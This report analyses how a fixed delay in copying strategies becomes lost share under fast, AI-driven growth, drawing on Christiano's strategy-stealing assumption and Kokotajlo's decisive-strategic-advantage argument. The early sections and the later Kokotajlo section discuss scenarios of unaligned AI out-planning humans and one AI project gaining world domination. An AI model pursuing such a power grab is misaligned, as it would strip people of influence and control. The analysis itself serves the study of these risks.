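# Imitation lags under rapid economic growth: how a fixed delay in copying becomes lost share

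## Copying a rival's strategy, shares of influence and doubling times

When one country or company finds a better way to produce things, others usually copy it after a while. The faster the economy grows in the meantime, the further behind they fall. If output doubles every 25 years, roughly the pace of the world economy today, a follower that does everything its leader does, but a year later, is about 3% smaller than the leader at any given time. If output doubles every year, as some researchers expect once machines can do all the work people do, the same follower is half the leader's size.

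That difference matters for a well-known argument in AI safety. It is roughly that people can keep their influence over the future without outsmarting a hostile AI, provided they have most of the world's resources and can use them as well as the AI uses its own. The argument does not specify how quickly they must do so.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1%. One would hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving human purposes. But the AI may know exactly what it wants, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and can plan for it from the first day, whereas people have yet to work out what they want in the long run. Christiano therefore needs a premise, which he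 calls the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that can gain them about as much flexible influence.

Flexible influence means resources and power whose use people can decide on later, such as money, computers and energy. An obscure parliamentary manoeuvre that advances only one set of values is not flexible, and Christiano accepts that others may be unable to copy it. His best case is resource gathering. An aligned AI, one that does what its users want, can copy exactly how an unaligned AI makes money and pay the proceeds into a different account. He concedes that he has no clean argument for the assumption in general, but treats it as a plausible default until someone finds enough ways for it to fail.

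Christiano gets from the assumption to the figure of 99% with a symmetry argument taken from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her game, each player submits one action, and a rule then gives every player a share of the winnings based on all the actions and on a fact about the world that nobody knows beforehand. The game is called "unit-sum" because the shares, which are never negative, always add up to one. It is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares.

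Suppose there are 100 equal players, the unaligned AI and 99 human groups. The AI chooses its action by some policy, possibly a random one, and each human group independently chooses its own action by the same policy. The rules don't distinguish between the players, so they all have the same expected share, which must be 1/100 because the shares add up to one. The humans together therefore expect 99%, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. In Taylor's general form, of which this is the case k = 100, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above one, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares, given the policies of everyone else. The 99 groups don't need to coordinate, which helps because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

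The guarantee protects only majorities. Taylor also constructs a symmetric game in which the players who name the most popular action split everything. If there are 1,000 possible actions, a majority can pick one at random and all play it, and an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing it. A minority can therefore end up with almost nothing, even though the rules treat all players alike. A commenter on the post also pointed out that in some games, even a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players can get no more than half.

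Taylor also raises a practical difficulty. To use another's strategy, a player has to know something about it, and in the real world the action that gains resources depends on the player's circumstances. A plan that suits the AI's mines and data centres may be useless to a group that has neither. The humans must therefore match the AI's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and she leaves open how to infer that from another agent's behaviour.

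### Strategies without dates

The game does not include time. Each player submits a single action, and these actions determine the shares. If we add time by counting "build the factories now" and "build the factories next year" as different actions, then a group that follows the AI's plan a year late has not played the AI's action, and the symmetry that gave it an equal share no longer holds. The theorem does not determine how much the group loses, which is an empirical question.

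Christiano explains in the comments under his post that the aligned AI finds a strategy by using whatever procedure its rival used to find it, so it need not observe and imitate the rival. (The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, where it means using a strategy that the other player could have used. Wei Dai, one of the commenters, suggested "strategy matching" as a better name.) On this reading, the two sides could in principle act on the same day. In practice, there can still be a lag. The humans' AI may reach the same ability some months later, its owners may want time to check its plans, or they may have the plan on time but lack the machine tools to carry it out.

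Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. They include a failure to align AI, values that drift between generations, institutions that pursue their own agendas, and the need to keep humans alive and sane, which a paperclip maximiser does not share. None of the eleven is a delay in copying. Wei Dai's "cryptic strategies", which the aligned AI cannot observe or understand, come fairly close, but the worry there is whether humans can match the strategy at all.

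Christiano observes that colonising space faster would put more resources within reach, but he thinks the effect is small, because astronomical events take millions of millennia and human decisions shift the schedule by decades. He is considering a delay that affects everyone, which slightly reduces the total without changing how it is divided. When a delay affects one party but not its rival, the division changes, and a few decades, or even a few months, may matter a great deal.

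### Terms

The leader is the group that first adopts a better strategy or technology, and the follower is a group that adopts it later. The other quantities are these:

- Doubling time (T) is the time a growing quantity takes to double. An economy that produces 100 units in 2030 and 200 in 2055 has a doubling time of 25 years.
- Growth rate (g) is the continuous rate of growth per year, equal to 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. For a doubling time of 25 years it is 0.028, or 2.8% a year; for a doubling time of one year it is 0.693.
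- Imitation lag (L) is the calendar time between the leader's adoption of something and the follower's equally effective use of it. If the leader's automated factories run smoothly from March 2030 and the follower's run as well from March 2031, the lag is one year.
- Lag in doublings (L/T) is the imitation lag divided by the doubling time. A lag of one year is 0.04 doublings in today's economy, one doubling if output doubles yearly and twelve if it doubles monthly.
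- Relative size is the follower's output or resources divided by the leader's. A follower that produces 50 units beside a leader's 100 has a relative size of one half.
- Share is a group's fraction of the total held by all groups. If the same two groups are the only ones, the follower's share is one third.

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It is smaller than 1 because growth compounds within the year, so an economy growing at a continuous rate of 69.3% ends the year 100% larger. At today's slow growth rates, the continuous and annual rates are nearly equal.

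The lag lasts until the follower's copy is equally effective, so a country that buys the leader's first robot on the day it goes on sale, but needs two more years before its factories get as much out of such robots, has a lag of two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower in AI development, uses a closely related measure called the calendar lag, the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and can catch up both through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of technology from those who have it to those who do not. The calendar lag describes the follower's overall position, whereas an imitation lag applies to one technology or strategy. The two are equal if the follower copies everything with the same delay.

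### Why share counts

A lag seldom makes a follower poorer in absolute terms, because the follower still grows along with the economy. That might be enough if only living standards mattered. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that within a decade or so of full automation every human could have the living standard of a wealthy American. But a population could live that well and still have almost no say in what happens next.

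The strategy-stealing assumption is about shares of influence. Taylor defines these shares so that they add up to one, which means one player can gain only if another loses. Christiano thinks of the long run in the same way because he believes that what can eventually be achieved depends mostly on facts about distant stars that nobody can yet change. Extinction aside, he thinks present decisions mainly affect how much weight different preferences carry relative to each other. Military strength is also relative, so a country whose arsenal doubles while its neighbour's quadruples becomes less secure. According to Binder, military strength still depends on industrial capacity.

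Even at ordinary growth rates, a region can grow richer while its share of world output falls. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects that the euro area will grow by 0.8% in 2026 and the world economy by 2.5%. At those rates, the euro area will be richer at the end of the year, but its share of world output will have shrunk by about 1.7% of its starting value. If both rates lasted for 41 years, the euro area would produce nearly 40% more than it does now, and its share would have halved.

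The euro area in this example loses share because it grows more slowly year after year. With a constant lag, the follower loses share only while the gap opens. After that, if growth is steady and exponential, both economies grow at the same rate and their relative size stays constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the United States and Britain as an example. If the American economy is eight times the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it will still be eight times as large a century later. Under steady growth, a lag of a year or two is easy to overlook because the relative gap it leaves is small and doesn't widen.

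### How fast output doubles, and how fast it might

World output now doubles roughly every 25 to 30 years. At market exchange rates, the World Bank estimates growth of 2.9% for 2025 and forecasts 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for both 2027 and 2028, which gives doubling times between 24 and 28 years. Weighting by purchasing power counts poorer, faster-growing countries more heavily, so growth over the same years is between 2.9% and 3.5% and the doubling time is between 20 and 24 years. The International Monetary Fund's forecast of 3.1% for 2026, reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), implies about 23 years. Forethought gives roughly 30 years as the recent historical figure for individual countries. The arithmetic of lags does not depend on which figure is used, and 25 years is a convenient round number.

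The yearly doubling is Binder's estimate for a hypothetical economy in which robots and AI supply all the labour. He calculates how fast it could expand from the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. At present people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would stand idle without workers to run them. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could reinvest nearly all its output, and on his figures it would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. He counts physical output rather than GDP, assumes no new technology, and expects the first doubling to take several years because there are so few robots to begin with. Forethought thinks the doubling time could plausibly fall to weeks at the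 limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists expect no significant acceleration from AI.

A few years' delay matters when only one side suffers it. By Binder's own arithmetic, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Binder does say in passing that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" beside the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive, but that is a fair remark only about the date of the boom.

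There are three views on whether a two-year lag would still last two years in such an economy. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that leaks and spying would happen only slightly faster than they do now even if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, so an ordinary lead could become large enough for world domination. In a later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew a central step of that argument, reasoning that leads measured in calendar time shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, at least where most new ideas are open to everyone. Forethought examines superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and finds that a large economy would then grow faster than smaller ones, so its early lead would widen by itself unless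 the others could copy its technology fast enough.

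## What a fixed delay costs at different doubling times

Whether imitation lags would shrink as growth sped up is disputed, but a few lines of algebra give the share lost to a lag of any given length.

### From a shifted path to a relative size

Suppose the leader's output doubles every T years. If it produces Y₀ at time zero, then at time t it produces

Y₀ × 2^(t/T).

A follower that does everything the leader does, but L years later, produces at time t what the leader produced at time t − L:

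Y₀ × 2^((t − L)/T).

Dividing the follower's output by the leader's gives

relative size = 2^(−L/T).

The follower stays the same fraction of the leader's size over time. That fraction depends only on the lag L divided by the doubling time T, which is the lag measured in doublings. A follower one month behind in an economy that doubles monthly is half the leader's size, and so is a follower 25 years behind in an economy that doubles every 25 years.

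In terms of the growth rate g, the fraction left after a lag of L is e^(−gL). When the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the loss is close to g × L, so a one-year lag at 2.8% growth means a loss of about 2.8%. This approximation overstates the loss when the lag is longer relative to the doubling time. For a one-year lag in an economy that doubles every year, it gives 69%, but the true loss is 50%.

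If the two groups are otherwise equal and there is nobody else, the follower's share is its relative size divided by one plus its relative size, which simplifies to

share = 1/(1 + 2^(L/T)).

The lag cuts the follower's relative size by the same factor even if the two groups would otherwise differ in size. A group that would have been ten times as large as its rival is only five times as large if it lags by one doubling time.

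Nelson and Phelps used this calculation in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). In their model, the lag runs from the invention of a technique to its use, and better-educated managers have a shorter lag. (Their evidence was that more educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods earlier.) With a constant lag, the technology in use improves as fast as the technology available, but stays at a lower level. Shortening the lag raises that level by an amount proportional to the rate of progress, so this kind of education has no benefit if technology stands still, and its benefit grows as progress speeds up. By the same formula, a follower that shortens its lag by one month becomes 0.2% larger in an economy that doubles every 25 years, 6% larger in one that doubles every year, and twice as large in one that doubles every month.

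Nelson and Phelps thought the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques were, so they moved from a fixed lag to a model in which the follower improves faster the further behind it is. A fixed lag is still the natural place to begin, because it separates the effect of growth from any change in how quickly people copy.

### Losses for a lag of one year and a lag of one month

The table gives the follower's relative size and its share, for two groups that are equal apart from the lag.

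| Doubling time | Relative size, one year behind | Share, one year behind | Relative size, one month behind | Share, one month behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 97% | 49.3% | 99.8% | 49.9% |
| 10 years | 93% | 48.3% | 99.4% | 49.9% |
| 4 years | 84% | 45.7% | 98.6% | 49.6% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 48.6% |
| 6 months | 25% | 20% | 89.1% | 47.1% |
| 3 months | 6.3% | 5.9% | 79.4% | 44.2% |
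| 1 month | 1/4096 | 0.02% | 50% | 33.3% |

The follower's share falls slowly at first. With a doubling time of four years, a follower one year behind is 16% smaller than the leader, but its share of their combined output is only about four percentage points below half. Once the lag is several doublings long, the follower adds so little to the total that its share nearly equals its size relative to the leader.

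The upper rows describe existing economies, starting with the world economy at its present pace. The IMF forecasts 7.0% growth for India in 2026 (Hou Xintong, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, Yicai, 2026), a rate that would double its output in about ten years. Single industries can grow faster than any national economy. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time of robot production at about three years. At that pace, a producer one year behind is 79% of the leader's size.

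Four years is roughly the doubling time at 18% annual growth, the rate Latham-Proença (2026) assumes in *Catch-up growth after AI* for an economy in which machines do all the work. He takes it from a numerical example by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which each dollar of machinery yields 50 cents of output a year and people end up investing 56% of what they produce. He says 18% is neither an empirical estimate nor his precise forecast. Stronger investment or more productive machines would raise the rate, and shortages of land, energy or materials would lower it.

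The one-year row corresponds to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar similarly estimate in *The industrial explosion* that robot factories using present physical technology, with AI doing all the thinking, could reproduce themselves about once a year. They also argue, from experience curves and from biology, that microscopic machines could eventually do so in days or weeks. In *Outside View of Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson counts perhaps four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, caused by animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and extrapolates to a next one with a doubling time of a week to a month. Four cases are weak evidence for a forecast, so the monthly row is best read as an outer limit.

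That row may also be physically unrealistic, because the formula assumes that the leader keeps doubling for the whole lag. With a one-year lag, monthly doubling means 12 doublings, which multiplies output by 4,096. Weekly doubling would mean 52 doublings and multiply output by several quadrillion, which no economy confined to the Earth could reach. If the leader hits a limit after five doublings, a follower that stood still in the meantime falls at most five doublings behind, however long the lag.

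History offers a milder version of the same contrast. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, also by Hanson, uses estimates in which world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past 7,000 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, the doubling time has approached about 15 years. In the age of farming, a region that always adopted its neighbours' methods a century late would have been 7% smaller than they were. At a 15-year doubling time it would be 1% of their size, and at today's slower 25 years, 6%. No real region has lagged by a constant century in everything, but the example shows why the same delay would put a region much further behind in an industrial economy than in a farming one.

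The formula also converts a size advantage into a lead in time. A leader that is R times the follower's size is ahead by T × log₂(R) years, so a leader twice as large is ahead by one doubling time. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast interview, raises the possibility that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. The formula also gives 30 years if output doubles every 30 years, the doubling time Forethought uses for recent history. If output doubled every year, the same twofold advantage would be a lead of 12 months.

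### Where the loss comes from

A constant lag leaves relative size unchanged under steady growth, so a follower that is half the leader's size must have fallen to half earlier, when the leader's growth had sped up and the follower's had not.

Suppose that both groups start with 100 units and grow at the rate g₀. At time zero, the leader adopts a strategy that raises its growth rate to g, and the follower adopts the same strategy L years later. By then the leader's output has multiplied by e^(gL) and the follower's by only e^(g₀L). From that moment both grow at g, so their relative size settles at

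exp(−L(g − g₀)).

In this example, a leader and a follower each start with 100 units. The leader adopts a strategy that cuts its doubling time from today's 25 years to one year, and the follower adopts it a year later. After six months, the leader has 141 units and the follower has 101. After a year, they have 200 and 103. Both then double every year, so after two years they have 400 and 206. The follower's size relative to the leader's falls from 100% to 51% in the first year and stays there.

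The table's figure of 50% for the same lag and doubling time is for a follower whose whole path is a year late, and which was therefore already 3% smaller before the acceleration began. The difference is negligible when growth speeds up enormously, but it matters more in the upper rows, where growth speeds up less. If two equal groups go from a 25-year doubling time to a ten-year one, a year apart, the follower ends up at 96% of the leader's size rather than the table's 93%. If growth doesn't change at all, groups that start equal stay equal.

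Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), which Latham-Proença wrote to accompany his technical note, compares this to a bicycle race. Two riders are 30 seconds apart on a flat road. When the leader reaches a descent, the distance between them grows, although they are still 30 seconds apart and are pedalling equally hard. If they ride at 10 metres a second on the flat and 20 metres a second downhill, the gap widens from 300 metres to 600. It widens only during the 30 seconds in which one rider is on the slope and the other is not. (Distance here stands for the logarithm of output, so that equal distances are equal ratios.)

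Real accelerations take time, and it might seem that a gradual one would be gentler on the follower. Latham-Proença shows that it ends in the same place. He compares two futures for the same developing country. In one, AI adds b(t) to the country's growth rate in year t, and in the other the same boost arrives D years later:

growth without delay = ordinary growth + b(t)

growth with delay = ordinary growth + b(t − D)

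The country's ordinary growth appears in both lines, so it cancels when he subtracts one from the other. This leaves the part of the boost that the undelayed country has had and the delayed one has not. The logarithm of the income ratio is therefore the sum of the boost over the last D years. Once the boost has been at its final level, B, for D years, the sum is B × D and the ratio is e^(BD). This is the same formula as before, with B for the extra growth and D for the lag. The length of the acceleration and the shape of the curve do not affect this ratio, so a slower acceleration only spreads the same loss over more years.

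In his main scenario, growth rises by 16 percentage points over 15 years and the delay is ten years. Multiplying the rise in growth by the delay gives 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, and e^1.6 is 4.95, so the delayed country ends up with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. The gap widens for 25 years, the 15 years of acceleration plus the ten of delay. If the acceleration took five years, the same gap would open in 15 years.

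Because only the product of the delay and the extra growth matters, halving either one helps the follower equally, bringing the ratio down from 4.95 to 2.2. A short delay during a large acceleration can therefore set the follower back as much as a long delay during a small one. According to Coefficient Giving, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, a further loss of a factor of five. Two extra percentage points of growth arriving 80 years late would produce the same factor, since 0.02 × 80 is also 1.6. Mali has not followed Britain's path 80 years behind, so this calculation does little to explain why it is poor. It does give a sense of the scale of the AI scenario, in which a ten-year delay widens the gap by about as much as two centuries of industrialisation did.

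### Strategies that bring only part of the growth

The follower's loss depends on g − g₀, the growth that the copied strategy adds, not on the total growth rate. Suppose an economy already doubles every year, and the leader finds a strategy that raises the growth rate by a tenth, from 0.693 to 0.762. A follower that copies the strategy a year late ends up at 93% of the leader's size. If the strategy had created all of the original growth, the same delay would have left the follower at half the leader's size.

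Much of what makes an economy grow is already widely available. A group that has robots, power stations and competent AI, and is late only with a better motor or a better way to run a warehouse, is like the 93% follower. The table above is for a group that is late with everything. But when growth is fast enough, being late with even a small part of it can mean losing a large share. If output doubles monthly and the new strategy again adds a tenth to the growth rate, a year's delay leaves the follower with 44%.

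Latham-Proença varies the size of the boost by changing how much of the remaining human work machines eventually take over. If they take over all of it, growth reaches 18%, and the same ten-year delay leaves the country with about 20% of the income it would have had without the delay. If they take over three-quarters, growth reaches 12.1% and the country ends up with about 36% of that income. If they take over half, the figures are 7.7% and about 57%. Automating half the work brings much less than half the extra growth because, in his model, each further tenth of the work multiplies growth (before deducting the wear on machines) by the same factor of about 1.13. The exact figures depend on this curve, which he calls a transparent shortcut, but any smaller boost would mean a smaller loss.

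A group usually copies many strategies at once, with different delays. If each strategy adds its own amount to the growth rate, the losses multiply, and together they equal the loss from a single lag that averages the separate lags, weighted by how much growth each strategy brings. Suppose an economy doubles yearly, and the follower copies the strategies behind nine-tenths of its growth within a month but takes a year to copy the rest. The weighted lag is a little over two months, so the follower's relative size is 89%, and more than half of that loss comes from the slow tenth.

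In Krugman's well-known trade model, from *A 'Technology Gap' Model of International Trade* (1985), each country lags behind the best available techniques by a fixed number of years, and those techniques improve faster for some products than for others. Grossman and Helpman, in *Technological Determinants of Trade* (1995), give the more advanced country's productivity advantage in a product as e^(gd), where g is the product's annual rate of improvement and d is the difference between the two countries' lags in years. If the difference is five years, the leader is 5% more productive in a good that improves by 1% a year, and more than twice as productive in one that improves by 15%. These ratios stay constant even though both countries keep improving.

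Trade reduces the effect on incomes. The lagging country makes the products that improve slowly, in which it is barely behind, and imports the rest. Its wages are lower than the leader's only by the productivity gap in the product on the borderline between the two countries' specialties. If that product improves by 4% a year, the leader's wages are 22% higher. So a lagging country can be nearly as rich as the leader and still produce none of the fastest-improving goods. This does little harm to its consumers, but it could matter a good deal if those goods include weapons or computer chips and the leader stops selling them.

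Some strategies don't raise the growth rate. A better layout might make every factory 20% more productive and then bring no further gains. A late follower catches up when it adopts the layout, unless the leader has meanwhile invested the extra output in something that lasts. A temporary burst of growth has a similar effect if the follower eventually gets the full burst too. The permanent loss in the formula occurs only if the strategy raises the growth rate permanently.

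### Losses that compound: growth that keeps accelerating

A follower that stays L years behind the leader loses relative size at a rate equal to the leader's current growth rate minus its growth rate L years ago. The follower's relative size stays constant if those two rates are equal and shrinks if the leader is growing faster now.

A single acceleration therefore reduces the follower's relative size once. Another acceleration reduces it again, even if the lag has not grown. Suppose two groups start equal with a doubling time of 25 years, and the follower adopts each improvement one year after the leader. If the doubling time falls to one year, the follower's relative size settles at 51%. It settles at 26% if the doubling time falls to six months, and at 6% if it falls to three months, so the last step removes about three-quarters of the follower's remaining relative size.

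The ratio of the follower's size to the leader's settles only if each growth rate lasts until the follower has reached it too. If growth keeps accelerating, the follower's relative size keeps falling. Latham-Proença includes this among the possible futures after his 25 years, with the gap growing as long as the boost does. He also considers a future in which growth slows again. The follower then still benefits from the end of the boost after the leader has used it up, and the gap closes.

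This kind of compounding doesn't require a size advantage, because both groups go through the same sequence of growth rates, one later than the other. Forethought argues that a larger economy would also accelerate faster than a smaller one, which would add to the divergence.

### Losses that compound: copying one step at a time

The lag itself can also grow. A strategy often has several steps, and the lag is much longer if a follower has to finish copying one step before starting the next than if it can copy them at the same time.

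In a hypothetical case, rapid growth requires five new steps, such as refining a material, making precision parts from it, building machine tools with the parts, building robots with the tools, and running factories with the robots. The leader has all five working, and its output doubles every four months. The follower needs two months to copy each step and barely grows until it has all five.

If the follower can work on all five steps at once, it finishes after two months, with a lag of 0.5 doublings and a relative size of 71%. If it can start each step only when the previous one works, it needs ten months, which gives a lag of 2.5 doublings and a relative size of 18%. Each step takes two months in both cases, so someone who measured how long it took to copy a typical step could easily conclude that the follower was close behind in both.

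The example makes the pessimistic assumption that the follower gets no benefit until the fifth step is complete. If each step instead brought a fifth of the growth as soon as it worked, a follower copying in sequence would gain these benefits after two, four, six, eight and ten months. The average delay would be six months, or 1.5 doublings, and the follower's relative size would be 35%. That is about twice the 18% in the example, but still half of what the follower would have if it could copy the steps together.

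The lag also depends on how quickly the leader produces new steps. If the steps are at least two months apart, a follower that needs two months to copy each one is never more than two months behind, even if it copies strictly in sequence, because it finishes each step by the time the next appears. If the leader takes a new step every six weeks, the follower falls two weeks further behind with each. By the fifth step it is four months behind, which is one doubling, so it is half the leader's size.

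If the leader never stops, the follower keeps losing share. The follower completes three steps in the time the leader completes four, so if growth comes from these steps, it grows at three-quarters of the leader's rate. Every 16 months the leader doubles four times and the follower three, so the follower's relative size halves. The follower's disadvantage is now a slower growth rate rather than a fixed lag. The euro area has also grown more slowly than the rest of the world, but it took four decades to lose half its relative size.

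Which case applies depends on the technology. Many physical steps can overlap. Epoch AI finds that most robot components do not limit production. The main exception is high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, whose supply caps humanoid robot output at about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the current level. A group that wanted to make more could build the gearbox plant and the robot factory at the same time. With software, the group may be able to skip steps altogether, because if it obtains a finished AI model, it gets all the improvements that went into the model without having to repeat them in order.

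Production skill is harder to acquire this way. Grossman and Helpman describe work by the economists Nancy Stokey and Alwyn Young in which firms learn by making things, but can learn only a limited amount from each product. Advanced products are too expensive to make at first. Experience with one generation of a product, such as personal computers, lowers the cost of the next until it is worth producing. A follower in such an industry can buy the newest product and take it apart, but may still have to work through the earlier generations before it can make the product at a reasonable cost.

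How much this matters depends on which firms learn from production experience. In the simpler models that Grossman and Helpman review, if firms everywhere learn from what any firm produces, productivity in each industry improves at the same pace in all countries, so no country falls further behind. If firms learn only from production in their own country, each country gets steadily better at what it already makes, and its advantage in those products grows for as long as the learning continues. They also mention an intermediate case, in which the experience reaches other countries after a lag.

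## The view that delays stay fixed while growth accelerates

A follower loses more from a given delay as growth speeds up, but only if the delay doesn't shrink in the meantime. There are two main arguments that it might not. Kokotajlo, in his 2019 essay, relies mostly on secrecy, because he sees no reason why companies should leak 10 or 100 times faster just because their research moves that much faster. Latham-Proença, in his 2026 model of developing countries, relies on cost. A machine that is worth buying where wages are high may not be worth buying for another ten years where they are low. Both arguments also depend on growth accelerating a great deal, which most economists don't expect.

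### Thirty years of progress in three years or less

Kokotajlo had heard Christiano describe the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He accepts that description but argues that it still leaves a chance of 30% or more that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. He was responding to the many people who expect AI to transform the economy gradually, with many companies and countries taking part, and who conclude that nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They often cite Christiano.

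He begins by asking how the strongest country of a given year would have fared against the whole world of 30 years earlier. He makes the comparison using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead has about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910, and that the leading power had at least that advantage over the world of 30 years earlier several times in the past 300 years. His evidence is mostly military. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. A fighter plane could keep shooting down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He says he is not a historian but feels fairly confident.

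A 30-year lead would have meant much less before industrialisation. When world output doubled every 900 years, an economy grew by about 2% in 30 years. With a doubling time of 25 years, it grows to 2.3 times its size. Even at that rate, a country with a tenth of world output would produce only about a quarter of what the whole world had produced 30 years earlier, which is not enough to conquer that world by outproducing it. Kokotajlo's claim therefore depends on the quality of weapons, which output figures largely miss. If he is right about the weapons, relative economic size understates what a lead is worth in a war. But warships and fighter planes are examples that favour his claim, because new designs of both made old ones almost useless.

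If progress runs ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, three years bring as much change as 30 years did then, and if it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years (less than four months) is enough. A doubling time of 25 years falls to two and a half years in the first case and three months in the second, and the lead is 1.2 doublings in both. As growth speeds up, a project needs a shorter lead in calendar time, so a gap that nobody would notice today could become decisive.

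### How one project could stay ahead

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to argue that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project can use its own secret discoveries and everything that anyone has published, but not its rivals' secrets.

Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a year, each of nine rivals makes ten, and they all publish half. After two years the rivals have made 180 discoveries and the leader has made 24. Everyone can use the 102 published discoveries, but the leader also has 12 secret ones, while each rival has ten. The leader is therefore ahead of every rival, although the rivals together have done more than seven times as much research.

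The leading project is only slightly ahead, with 114 usable discoveries to 112. If nobody published anything, the figures would be 24 and 20. The lead depends on how much the projects keep secret, and Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition while still using what others publish.

His argument also depends on their secrets staying secret. He argues that people will still work in companies and governments, over more or less the same internet, so leaks and successful spying should happen only slightly more often than they do now. AI might make spying easier or harder, and he says he isn't particularly confident about which. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. That example is stronger evidence about how long it takes to build something once the secret is out, which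 is also part of an imitation lag, than about secrecy.

A company that keeps its discoveries to itself also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Kokotajlo thinks investors would tolerate this for about five years. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that Britain would have had to keep its secrets for 30 years, which is much harder than keeping them for three, and that secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from an AI project. He expects laggards to find pooling their work harder than forming a trade bloc, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. In his view, a coalition that did succeed would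 be another project that might win.

In the scenario he sketches, the leading project starts a year ahead of the next, a gap he thinks is normal for technology projects. Spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months midway through the transition. He writes that six months by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started from, they would equal only five to 50 years. A six-month lead matches 30 years of industrial progress only if progress is at least 60 times faster, and a one-year lead only if it is at least 30 times faster. So unless progress has by then gone beyond Christiano's range, the scenario works only in the upper part of that range.

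Another problem is that the reasons for slow leaks and weak coalitions depend on human researchers and institutions. If research is moving 100 times faster, AI is presumably doing most of it, and how quickly people gossip, change jobs or meet face to face may no longer matter much. Kokotajlo later gave up the assumption that leads stay the same length in calendar time as progress speeds up.

### Automation that arrives ten years late

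Latham-Proença's argument needs no secrets. He treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes, each of which either a person or a machine can do. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks, then, leaving aside improvements in workers' own productivity,

output = (machines/f)^f × (workers/(1 − f))^(1 − f).

The machines are spread over their share of the tasks and the workers over the rest. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one cannot make up for skipping another. If machines do 40% of the tasks, doubling the machines raises output by 32%, because the same workers still have to do everything else. If machines do 90%, doubling them raises output by 87%. When machines do all the tasks, twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines, so the economy can grow as fast as its owners choose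 to reinvest.

In the model, f rises along an S-curve. The cost of doing a task by machine falls at a steady rate, and a few tasks are very easy to automate, a few are very hard, and most are somewhere between, so automation starts slowly, speeds up and then slows down. Latham-Proença's central guess is that the transition takes 15 years in the leading economies, with a few years for software and research and roughly another decade for power stations, factories, logistics and regulation. He says this figure is tentative. (He calls the length of the transition T, but in this report T is the doubling time.) His equations put growth in the leading economies at 4.4% after five years, 12% after ten and 18% after 15, so the doubling time falls from 35 years to about 16, then to less than six, then to about four.

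A poorer country goes through the same curve later, with a lag of ten years in his central case. After ten years, when the boost is only just reaching the country, his equations put its income at 71% of what it would have been without the delay. Five years later the figure is 38%, because the country is still in the slow early part of its curve when it would otherwise have been growing fastest. It falls to 23% after 20 years and levels off after 25 at 20%, about the same share as before.

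The model covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which Coefficient Giving counts among the leaders. The income they would lose over the 25 years has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 years of current world output. Because the loss is exponential in the lag, each year cut from the lag would leave these countries 17% richer at the end of the period.

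### Where the ten years come from

Coefficient Giving gives four reasons why poorer countries would automate late. AI is better at cognitive tasks than at physical ones, and much of the American economy consists of work like banking, law and software, while Mali depends more on farming and mining. Poorer countries also have little money to buy machines and must borrow at higher interest rates. A boom in the rich countries would probably draw capital away from poorer ones and raise those rates further.

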